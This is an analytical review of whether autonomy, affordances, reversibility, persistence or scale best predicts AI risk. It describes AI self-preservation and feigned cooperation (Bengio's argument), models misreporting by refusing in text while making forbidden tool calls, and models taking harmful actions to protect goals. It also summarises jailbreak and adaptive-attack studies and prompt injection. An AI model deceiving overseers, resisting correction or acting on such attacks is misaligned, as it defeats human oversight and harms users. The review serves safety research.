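# Is the Reactive versus Autonomous Distinction the Right Axis for AI Risk?

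## Reactive and autonomous systems, and how to test an axis of risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much they do before a person next takes part. A reactive system, such as a chatbot answering a question, runs only when someone prompts it and returns an output for that person to use. An autonomous system chooses and carries out successive steps without a person taking part in each, as a coding agent does when it edits files, runs tests and edits again. Autonomous systems are generally considered more dangerous. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the usual reason: agents act with less human oversight, so they have more room to misread what a user wants and to take actions with unintended consequences.

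Harm might depend more on other properties than on autonomy. One is a system's affordances, the actions its tools, permissions and surroundings make possible. Another is reversibility, meaning how fully and how soon people can undo an effect, and how much money and effort that takes. A third is persistence, meaning memory, permissions or running processes that carry over from one session to the next. A fourth is the scale of deployment, the number of people and interactions that one model or product serves. A chat-only system, which affects the world only through what people read or hear from it, usually has little autonomy but may operate at enormous scale.

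### One task done two ways

Suppose an employee is claiming expenses from a business trip. With a chat-only system, she uploads a photo of a receipt and asks for the amount, the vendor and the expense category. The model produces a few lines of text and stops. She can compare the text with the receipt before she copies it into the expense form and submits it. Nothing reaches the company's accounts until she does, so she has a chance to catch a misread figure before it costs anyone money, though she may not check.

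Anthropic describes the same chore as a job for an agent. The agent reads the request and chooses a sequence of steps: transcribe each photo, pull out the amount and vendor, categorize the expense, and submit it through the company's system. After each action, it observes the result and chooses what to do next. In the example, the expense system flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. Once it gets approval, it revises the plan and continues. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, distinguishes agents from other systems by this loop of planning, acting, observing and repeating. It uses "planning" for outputs that resemble the products of human planning, without claiming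 that the underlying process resembles human thought.

A person can step in at many points in the loop. The employee can set permissions beforehand that always allow some actions, block others and require approval for the rest. She can also review the whole plan before work starts, approve each submission, answer the agent's question about the cap, interrupt the agent halfway, or check the expense record afterward. Several of these controls are in the harness, the software around the model that runs the loop and holds its instructions and guardrails. For example, a harness rule against submitting anything without confirmation would give the employee control of the last step again, as in the chat version. But people may not check carefully at every point. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts when a task takes dozens of actions.

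### Autonomy, agency, capability and affordance

Autonomy is how much a system does between points of human involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision, because developers can choose how often a system must consult its user without changing the system's abilities or environment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes it as a property of the whole deployment that emerges from the model's behavior, the product's design and the user's habits.

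The company's data on Claude Code, its coding agent, support the broader view because they show patterns of use that nobody could have determined from the product's design. By default, users must approve each action by hand. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many have moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

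Agency, the pursuit of goals across steps and obstacles, is different from autonomy. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent whose only tool is a calculator. If it runs all day in the background of an application, processing large volumes of sums without supervision, it has high autonomy but very little agency. An agent that has many tools but asks for feedback before it proceeds would have more agency and less autonomy. Their notion of agency includes the agent's tools, but it helps to treat these separately, as affordances, because an operator can remove a tool without changing how the model pursues goals.

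Capability, finally, is what a model could do if someone gave it suitable tools and permissions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars. The same model could power both. Capability does not determine autonomy either. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted work time in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas we would expect jumps if capability alone were driving it.

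### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by what the user still has to do. They take one request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, and vary only the user's part in it, keeping the model, tools and environment constant.

| User's role | How the work goes | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches, summarizes pages and completes code | Full control; the agent acts only when the user invokes it |
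| Collaborator | User and agent divide the tasks and work in parallel on a shared document | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans and executes, and asks about direction, sources and preferences | The user can comment, pause and request changes, perhaps without a way to take over |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a login, an access key or a sign-off | The user can approve or reject, and can list beforehand the actions that need approval |
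| Observer | The agent turns the original request into a finished report | The user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues worry that bored users of approver-level agents will approve actions without looking, and that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit this. They also argue that an agent's level alone doesn't show how dangerous it is. An observer-level agent that can earn money on its own would score as more dangerous on a test of unaided success than an approver-level agent that can do the same after one click, yet in practice the risks are similar. The extra human involvement lowers risk only if the person would sometimes refuse. They allow that an observer-level agent may be justifiable inside a sealed simulation, where its mistakes cannot affect the outside world.

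### An older meaning of "reactive"

In the software-agent research of the 1990s, an agent could be both reactive and autonomous. *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) listed four properties that a single agent was supposed to have: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. Reactivity meant perceiving the environment and responding to changes in good time. The closest thing to its opposite on the list was pro-activeness, which meant taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal.

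Wooldridge and Jennings also used "reactive" to describe an architecture that has no central symbolic model of the world and does no complex symbolic reasoning. Rodney Brooks of MIT built mobile robots this way, from layers of simple behaviors such as avoiding obstacles. Their architecture was reactive, and they moved around on their own.

In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) call a thermostat autonomous because it acts on its environment without human intervention, but not an agent, because it lacks flexible action. They also discuss MYCIN, an early medical expert system that had no sensors and no means of acting. A user fed it information and it gave back advice. MYCIN is the ancestor of what people now call a reactive system, and the comparison with the thermostat shows that the current usage combines two separable features, waiting for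 a prompt and working only through a person.

### Three awkward systems

Automatic emergency braking reacts to an obstacle, but it also acts physically and gives nobody a chance to review the decision. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the familiar levels of self-driving, leaves it off the scale because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. It also fits neither side of the modern distinction between reactive and autonomous systems, because it returns no output for a person to use and does not work through a series of chosen steps. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), which draws on equipment and crash data covering 98 million vehicles, reports that the feature cut front-to-rear crashes by 46% in model years 2015–2017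 and by 52% in 2021–2023. Requiring the driver to approve each braking would lose most of that benefit, since the approval would usually come too late.

An assistant that fetches email during a request is a less puzzling case. Google's Gemini can "proactively tap into" a user's data across several Google services, according to *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The user must first turn the feature on and choose which apps to link (Woodward, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, 2026). If someone asks for travel advice and the assistant looks up an old booking that nobody mentioned, a person started the exchange and will read the answer, but the system chose to look up the booking, which is a small amount of autonomy. The larger change is in affordances, because the system can now access a private mailbox.

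A chatbot that sends its user scheduled updates is not strictly reactive, because it doesn't wait for a prompt, yet it only puts text in front of a person. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that run at set times, watch for changes, or start when a message arrives in Gmail or Slack. Event-triggered tasks can run up to 720 times a day for one user. Connecting a financial account may create a weekly finances update that the user never set up. These tasks differ from ordinary chat in their persistence, since a process and a permission outlast the conversation. Tasks that also send messages or change outside data go a step further, and they may pause until the user approves.

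### What a good axis must do

An axis of risk is a property used to rank systems from safer to more dangerous. It should predict harm when other things are equal, be measurable before deployment, and suggest a remedy when a system scores high.

A fair test of whether autonomy adds risk would compare the same model, with the same tools, tasks and users, at different levels of human involvement. Ordinary usage data doesn't allow that comparison. Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) for risk and for autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Routine checks on system health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Ranking these two groups by autonomy alone would reverse the order of their risk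 scores. But the groups also differ in what the systems could touch, some of the actions may have been simulated, and the risk score estimates what could go wrong, not realized harm, meaning harm that a real party suffered. The figures therefore show that more autonomous actions aren't always riskier, but they don't show how much danger autonomy adds to a given job.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy in advance with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it misses a chosen pass mark, a standby user gives approvals, then, if needed, advice and closer collaboration. The least involvement the agent needs to pass determines its autonomy level. This seems workable, though it may blur the distinction its designers want to draw between an agent that needs help because its developers built it to ask and one that needs help because it is not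 very good. Anthropic doubts that any test before release can fully characterize autonomy, because autonomy depends partly on what users do after release.

Autonomy does better as a guide to remedies. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the levels of driving automation into a six-step scale, from a system that depends entirely on its principal (the person or group directing it) to one that performs every task without oversight. They argue that a system's level helps determine where each kind of oversight belongs. The other candidate axes point to different remedies: removing a tool, keeping a backup, letting a permission expire, or releasing a product to fewer people at first.

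### Expected harm in five terms

An illustrative formula shows where the candidates differ:

**expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × S × (1 − r)**

N is the number of uses in some period, and p is the chance that an output or action is harmful. c is the share of harmful outputs and actions that people or safeguards catch in time. S is the average damage that harmful outputs and actions, caught or not, would each do if nobody stopped them or repaired their effects. r is the share of the damage that does occur that people later repair.

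| Candidate axis | Term it chiefly moves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | c falls | Fewer people see an action before it takes effect |
| Affordances | S rises | The same mistake can reach money, machines or records |
| Reversibility | r rises | Someone can restore what the system changed |
| Persistence | N rises, c may fall | Runs continue without prompts, and old errors carry over unseen |
| Scale of deployment | N rises | More people use the same system, so even a small p yields many harmful events |

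These assignments are rough. Autonomy can also raise p, depending on what counts as one use. If each of k steps has an independent chance q of a harmful error, and nobody intervenes, the chance of at least one such error in the whole task is 1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>. An agent might then look safer per step than a chatbot does per reply and still be more dangerous per task. A chat-only system also doesn't automatically have a high c, because its safeguard is the reader, and a persuasive or flattering answer may impair the judgment the reader needs to catch an error.

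Multiplying averages also assumes that the terms vary independently across uses, which they probably do not. The average of severity times the share that escapes checking equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. If the gravest actions are also the least supervised, the simple formula underestimates the risk. There is some sign of this in Anthropic's data, which it used to estimate that people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, a group that included searches for unknown software vulnerabilities. Complexity is not the same as severity, and Claude's classifications sometimes found human involvement where there was none, but the lower rate on complex tasks is still concerning.

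An average can also hide a catastrophe. A product that regularly causes small losses may have the same expected harm as one that is harmless for years and then fails disastrously. People can learn from the small losses, but after the disaster r may be close to zero. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and similar factors in one universal equation, because it obscures differences between the mechanisms of harm. They note that human misuse can do severe damage through systems with little autonomy. In such a case, c is low even though the user reads every output and approves every step, because the user wants the harm.

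## The argument that autonomy makes AI dangerous

People who consider autonomous systems more dangerous usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. A person who sees an output or action before it takes effect catches a useful share of the errors.
2. As autonomy rises, people see fewer actions beforehand, and each task contains more steps that can go wrong.
3. Systems that pursue goals have reasons to resist correction, because anyone who corrects them or switches them off may keep them from reaching those goals.
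4. So danger rises with autonomy.

The premises about review and longer tasks could support the conclusion without the premise about goals. An agent that only tries to do what its user asked could still send forty customers the wrong invoice before anyone checked. The premise about goals supports the conclusion only if systems that do more between human check-ins also tend to pursue goals more. People who make the argument seldom state that assumption.

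*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains the premises about review: any harm from a chat system has to pass through the user, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. This is a good reason to expect a difference when the harm would fall on someone other than the user, such as the owner of a database that an agent deletes, but a weaker one when the harm comes from misleading the user.

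### The case against ceding control

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people grow as users cede control, and that developers should stop short of full autonomy. They sort systems into five levels. At the first, a program prints the model's output, which doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of a program that developers wrote. At the third, a tool-calling model chooses a function and its inputs. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides what to do next and whether to continue. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code, beyond any constraints that people set in advance.

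Mitchell and her colleagues reviewed research, agent products, industry surveys and news articles to consider how autonomy affects fourteen values. They conclude that more autonomy means more risk for flexibility, privacy, safety and security. For five others, including efficiency and assistance to users, autonomy brings both benefits and risks. The remaining five, including accuracy and truthfulness, involve risks that come from the underlying model at every level of autonomy and increase with autonomy. A model that gives wrong facts as a chatbot may pick the wrong tool as an agent, and its errors can compound over several steps. Mitchell and her colleagues think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefits and risks, depending on the complexity of the task and the kind of human involvement.

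"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" takes its main historical example from 1980, when American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking different warning systems against one another. The example supports the premise that human review catches errors, but these reviewers had independent evidence to consult. A user who sees only an agent's own summary of its work has much less evidence to check.

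The analysis reviews products and arguments but doesn't measure harm. Its top level also mixes autonomy with affordances. An agent that could write and run new code, but only after its user approved each command, would have a dangerous tool and little autonomy. Another agent could run unattended for a week with a fixed set of tools and still be one level below the top. In discussing flexibility, Mitchell and colleagues mention that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. Withdrawing that access would remove the danger, however autonomous the agent was.

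### The case against agency

A system could also do great harm by competently pursuing the wrong goal. This is the main worry of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI designs.

According to this argument, developers cannot list everything they would find unacceptable, so any goal they write down leaves gaps. Even if a goal is well written, a system may learn a different one, because the two can produce the same behavior during training and testing and diverge only later. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve if the system keeps running and gains resources, so a sufficiently capable agent would tend to adopt self-preservation as a subgoal. While the agent was weaker than its overseers, its best strategy might be to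 appear cooperative. Bengio and his colleagues add that a model could acquire similar drives simply by imitating human text, since humans have them.

If Bengio and his colleagues are right, more human review would not be enough, because an agent hiding its aims would submit actions that looked acceptable and reviewers would approve them. Their argument doesn't require this outcome to be likely. They appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that the harm could be as severe as human extinction and that nobody knows its probability. Evidence that today's agents are mostly harmless therefore does little to rebut their argument.

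Bengio and colleagues break agency into three components: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances, because they cannot act on the world. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no comparable preference about the world. Bengio and colleagues claim that loss of human control requires all three components, so removing any one of them would prevent most of the danger.

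Their alternative, which they call Scientist AI, would have no goals and very few ways to act on the world. One part, the world model, generates explanations of the data. The other, the inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. With perfect training, each query would have exactly one correct output, so the system could not choose an answer for its effects on people. They expect scientists to use the system for research, including research on building more capable AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that an ordinary agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

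### Does human review catch errors?

To stop a harmful action, a reviewer has to look at it, recognize the harm and refuse. Suppose she properly reads half of an agent's requests and spots the problem in 60% of the harmful ones she reads. Even if she always refuses when she sees a problem, she stops 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the harmful actions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, can lower both the share of requests she reads and the share of problems she spots.

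Mitchell and her colleagues point out that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is right most of the time. A more accurate system can therefore lose part of its advantage. In a hypothetical example, the rate of harmful actions falls from 10% to 2%, but reviewers relax and catch 20% of them instead of 80%. The rate of uncaught harmful actions then falls only from 2% to 1.6%.

Anthropic's study of agent use shows how people supervise a coding agent, although it doesn't measure how many harmful actions they catch. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. It argues that good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. That seems plausible for coding, but most of the common reasons for interrupting concern getting the work done.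 In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. None of the five reasons listed is about danger as such, though some corrections may have prevented damage. Interrupting also works only if the user notices the problem before the harmful step is complete.

The model provides some of the oversight by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. It stops most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops are to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Coding is also relatively easy to review, because people can run the program and see whether it works. In law, medicine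 or finance, checking an agent's output may take about as much expertise as producing it.

Reviewers can also miss harmful actions if they read an agent's messages instead of checking what it did. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six frontier models simulated tools in fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance, then made harmful requests. Many of these were jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. In every model, they found cases where the final message refused the request although the model had made the forbidden tool call. One model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but in the same run it queried clinical data and exported a document with forbidden settings. When the instructions told the models to verify that each action was authorized, 219 such cases remained.

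An automatic check on the tool calls was more useful. When Cartagena and Teixeira used software to block forbidden calls and remove personal data from the tools' output, all six models leaked less information. The models attempted forbidden calls just as often, so the protection came entirely from the software. This weakens the premise that autonomy removes review, because software can check an agent's actions even when no person does, at least where someone has written down in advance what the agent must not do.

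### Longer chains of action

Longer tasks give errors more chances to occur. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a harmful error, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. But an agent observes the results of its actions and can sometimes correct its mistakes. If it corrects 80% of them before they do damage, the rate of harmful errors falls to 0.2% per step, and the chance of at least one in the whole task falls to about 10%.

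Models sometimes correct themselves in experiments. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports that a model sometimes attempted a harmful tool call early in a run, then reversed course and refused. The attempt does no harm in a simulation, but with a real bank account the first call might already have moved the money. Self-correction protects people when the damage happens slowly or someone can undo it.

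Most stretches of autonomous work have been short. The median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds in early 2026. When Anthropic's own employees used the product between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures show that autonomy can rise in a deployment while errors fall. They don't show that less intervention caused the better results, since a more reliable agent would both succeed more often and need less help. An organization that compared its agents over time might therefore find that the most autonomous ones were the safest, even if taking people out of the process made each agent somewhat more dangerous than it would otherwise have been.

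### Is goal pursuit the same as autonomy?

Like Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, the guardrail that Bengio and his colleagues propose could run continuously without consulting anyone, yet by their definition it would have no goals.

A chatbot that takes no steps on its own can still behave in goal-directed ways. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified, and traces it to two ordinary parts of training. Models first learn to imitate human text, and may pick up human drives along with the language. Companies then reward them for responses that human evaluators like, which encourages outputs that steer people's reactions. One of the paper's examples is sycophancy, the tendency of a system to agree with or flatter its users.

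*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* offers a useful design for testing whether goals lead to harmful behavior. The experimenters give a model a goal, a simulated mailbox, eight tools and the option of refusing. In the easiest version, they open the relevant messages for the model and add a note naming a harmful action as the only way to preserve the goal. In an intermediate version, they leave out the note, so the model has to infer the harmful option. In the hardest version, they open no messages, so the model has to find the facts first. Comparing the versions helps separate a model's willingness to do harm from its ability to discover the opportunity. Scoring is not straightforward, because an automated judge counted some polite requests as threats. The experimenters also supply the goal, so the design cannot show whether models develop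 dangerous goals on their own.

In his 2026 conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio reports that deceptive and self-preserving behavior has become more common as models have improved at reasoning and planning. This links danger to capability. It would support the conclusion that autonomy makes AI dangerous only if the same behavior became less common when people supervised the same models more closely.

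### Scientist AI as an agent

Bengio now puts less emphasis on giving up agents to make AI safe. In *Introducing LawZero*, he described the aim as a completely non-agentic AI without memory or a persistent state. In the 2025 paper, he and his colleagues listed turning Scientist AI into an agent among the dangers. Someone could do this by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding back the results. But in an April 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is to design an agent on the same principles, with the same kind of safety guarantees.

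The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose accordingly. Bengio wants one neural network both to propose actions and to serve as the guardrail that judges their harms. If developers trained the two functions separately, the part that proposes actions might learn to find harmful proposals that the guardrail wrongly accepts. He argues that training them together could keep the agent away from cases where the guardrail's estimates were unreliable.

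The formal safety argument that LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced in July covers the predictor and not the agent. It depends on how developers prepare the data and train the system. They label most text as a claim that someone made, so that the predictor doesn't treat it as fact, and they never reward a prediction for what happens after its release. The guardrail then compares the chance of harm if the system gives its answer with the chance if it withholds it. It does this in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer when

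**log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) > α**

for a chosen threshold α. To get past this check and cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries. Bengio and colleagues assume that such predictors are very rare among the networks that training might start from. Because no part of the training favors them, they prove that, under their assumptions about how training proceeds, it has only a small probability of producing one.

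The result depends heavily on those assumptions. Bengio and his colleagues state requirements for labeling the data but have not supplied a finished algorithm for doing it. They exclude misuse, as well as honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also judge danger by what an ideal reasoner would believe given the data, so a hazard the data didn't reveal could still cause harm. Wiblin, who conducted the interview for 80,000 Hours, notes that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory and think it may arrive too late to matter.

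If the extension to agents works, a system could do a lot without human involvement and still lack the goals that Bengio fears. The risk would then depend more on how developers had trained the system than on how often it consulted anyone. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than loss of control, because he sees a way to prevent loss of control. Such a group could do enormous damage with systems that never resisted an instruction.

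### Which actions people leave to agents

The scores that Claude gave to nearly a million tool calls don't show that the most autonomous actions in ordinary use tend to be the riskiest, which we would expect if autonomy made actions dangerous regardless of what they were. Besides the contrast between system health checks and moving reactive chemicals, Anthropic found that retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk, while cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 and 2.2. One group scored high on both scales, with 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk. It involved planting backdoors that steal access keys while looking like ordinary software features.

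Few of the groups Anthropic plotted combined high risk with high autonomy, but some did. About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 in the sample, although Anthropic's example of one is sending an email to a customer.

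The nearly empty corner may mean that autonomy adds little danger, or it may equally mean that people believe autonomy is dangerous and stay involved when the stakes are high. Few drivers go fast on icy roads, but that doesn't show that speed is harmless on ice. The risk scores don't show which explanation is right, because they estimate how bad a failure would be, while the premises about review concern how often a failure gets through.

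The scores are also uncertain because Claude assigned them without fixed criteria for each level, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Claude tended to overcount human involvement, so the true share of calls with a human in the loop is probably below 73%. Many of the riskiest groups, including much of the apparent data theft, were probably security evaluations. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the averages are a poor guide to fields such as medicine.

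Claude also scored the calls one at a time, so it could have missed harm caused by a sequence of individually harmless calls. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which such sequences of tool calls caused harm in over 90% of attempts. And Anthropic excluded any group with too few calls or customers. A rare and catastrophic use would probably have been in one of those groups, so the study is better evidence about typical use than about the extreme risks that concern Bengio.

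### The same model in chat and as an agent

Experiments can test the same model in chat and as an agent. Cartagena and Teixeira describe one in which Kumar and colleagues built a browser agent on GPT-4o. The agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviors when people had rewritten the prompts, although GPT-4o refused the same requests in chat.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model received matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools for tasks such as placing trades, retrieving patient records and changing grades. A program checked the tool calls for forbidden actions. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the gap, since the versions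 with tools explicitly asked the model to use them. Safety reminders in the instructions helped but didn't close the gap. For Gemma 3 27B the figure fell from 25% to 3%, and for Qwen3-14B only from 63% to 39%.

This measure counts only changes for the worse, so it leaves out requests that a model answered in chat but did not act on when it had tools. Qwen3-14B failed to refuse about 25% of harmful requests in chat and made unsafe calls on 54% of them with tools, so it seems to have become more dangerous. Command R 7B failed to refuse 33% in chat but made unsafe calls on only 11%, partly because it seldom used tools. These percentages are not strictly comparable, since a chat answer that isn't a refusal may be harmless. Even so, Gupta and colleagues' figures don't show that every model does more harm as an agent.

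In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested which part of the change from chat to tool use affects refusals. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests and introduced the change in stages. The table shows the share of requests that four of the models refused.

| Model | Ordinary chat | Agent-style instructions, no tools | Tools visible, text reply requested | Instruction to use the tools |
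|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 73% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 64% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 85% | 78% |

Agent-style instructions alone made little difference. Refusals fell once the tools were visible, even when the instructions still asked for a reply in text, and fell further when the instructions told the model to act. Across the eight models, refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower in tool use than in ordinary chat. Rodríguez and colleagues used a model to judge the text replies but checked for harmful tool calls once the tools appeared, and this change in scoring could account for some of the drop. They also found that the models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests. The models seem to have represented the harm but needed a stronger signal of it before refusing.

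Results also vary with the harness. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, both alone and inside each of five harnesses for scientific work. It made each request three times and counted the model as complying if any response was harmful. With the harness DrugAgent, GPT-5.2's compliance rate rose from 2% to 72%, but the rate for the newer GPT-6-Luna did not change. Another harness, STELLA, never changed a model's rate by more than two points, or one request. Adding a harness raised harmful compliance in ten of the twenty combinations, left it the same in six and lowered it slightly in four.

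The harnesses looked worse under an adaptive attack, which keeps rewording a request in response to the model's answers. The attack raised the success rate in 19 of the 20 combinations. For GPT-5.5, it succeeded on 2% of requests against the model alone and on 38% to 60% inside the harnesses. Lee and colleagues don't yet know whether the instructions, the tools or the repeated calls to the model are responsible. In all these cases the harmful output was an answer for a person to use, as in chat, so the extra danger did not come from an agent acting on the world by itself.

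A harness can also make a model safer. Rosser and Foerster searched automatically for safer multi-agent designs and reported a 79.4% improvement in safety, according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compares six models answering directly and through three kinds of harness. Because a harness can change safety this much in either direction, testing a model in chat is a poor way to certify an agent built on it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar case against question-and-answer tests.

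The comparisons have a serious gap as evidence about autonomy. They mostly test whether a model will help someone with bad intentions, whereas the premises about review concern mistakes on honest work. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* stresses that legitimate requests can also pose significant risk when an agent carries them out. The experimenters also mainly varied the tools, instructions and software around the model, not how often a person checked its work. Requiring approval before each tool call would make an agent less autonomous without changing which tools the model sees. If seeing the tools is what weakens refusals, the model would still attempt the harmful call, and the outcome would depend on whether the person approving it was paying attention.

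## Affordances: what a system can reach and change

Tools matter because they help create affordances, or possible actions. For example, an email tool lets an agent write to customers only if its account has permission to send and it can find their addresses.

Suppose an online shop has a model work through 200 customer complaints every night. Nobody watches while it runs, and a manager looks at the results each morning. The shop could set this up in three ways without changing the model's capability or its autonomy.

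| Deployment | What the model can do | What happens if it confuses two customers with the same name |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Read the complaints in its prompt and write a recommendation for each | The manager finds a wrong recommendation and can ignore it |
| Read-only tools | Also look up orders, addresses and payment records | A draft reply contains a stranger's address, which the manager may or may not notice before sending it |
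| Payment and deletion rights | Also issue refunds and delete accounts | The wrong person has the money, or has lost an account, before the manager arrives |

The model makes the same mistake each time, and the manager spends the same time checking. But when the model has payment and deletion rights, the manager checks only after the damage is done. In the formula for expected harm, affordances can therefore both raise S, the damage a harmful action would do, and lower c, the share of harmful actions caught in time, even though people are involved as often as before.

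Read-only access has its own dangers. The system can leak confidential records in what it writes, and outside text it reads may contain prompt injections, instructions an attacker has hidden for the model to follow.

### Capability, access and tendency

A central distinction in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) is between what a model could do and what its surroundings let it do. The paper starts from an AI system's effects on the world and traces their causes backward. Those effects come from the system's behavior, which depends on its affordances, capabilities and propensities (its tendencies to do one thing rather than another).

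A system's capabilities can be divided into three sets. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using those affordances to obtain more. For a model that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is an absolute capability but not a contextual one. A model that can browse but cannot add six-digit numbers could find an online calculator, so adding them is a reachable capability.

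The shop's three deployments have the same absolute capabilities but different contextual ones. Their reachable capabilities are harder to know. If the read-only version found an administrator's password in an old complaint, it might be able to issue refunds even though nobody gave it permission to.

Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and affordances "orthogonal", because either can change without the other. They therefore recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's affordances, even if the model stays the same. They expect capabilities and affordances to become correlated in very capable systems, because thieves would have more reason to steal such systems and the systems might be able to copy themselves elsewhere.

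Affordances and propensities don't seem to be fully independent. Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refused fewer harmful requests once tools were visible, so adding a tool may make harmful behavior more likely as well as more damaging. *AI Safeguards as Affordance Modulation* (2026) argues more generally that safeguards are properties of the relationship between models, agents and environments, and that current safeguards assume a human user.

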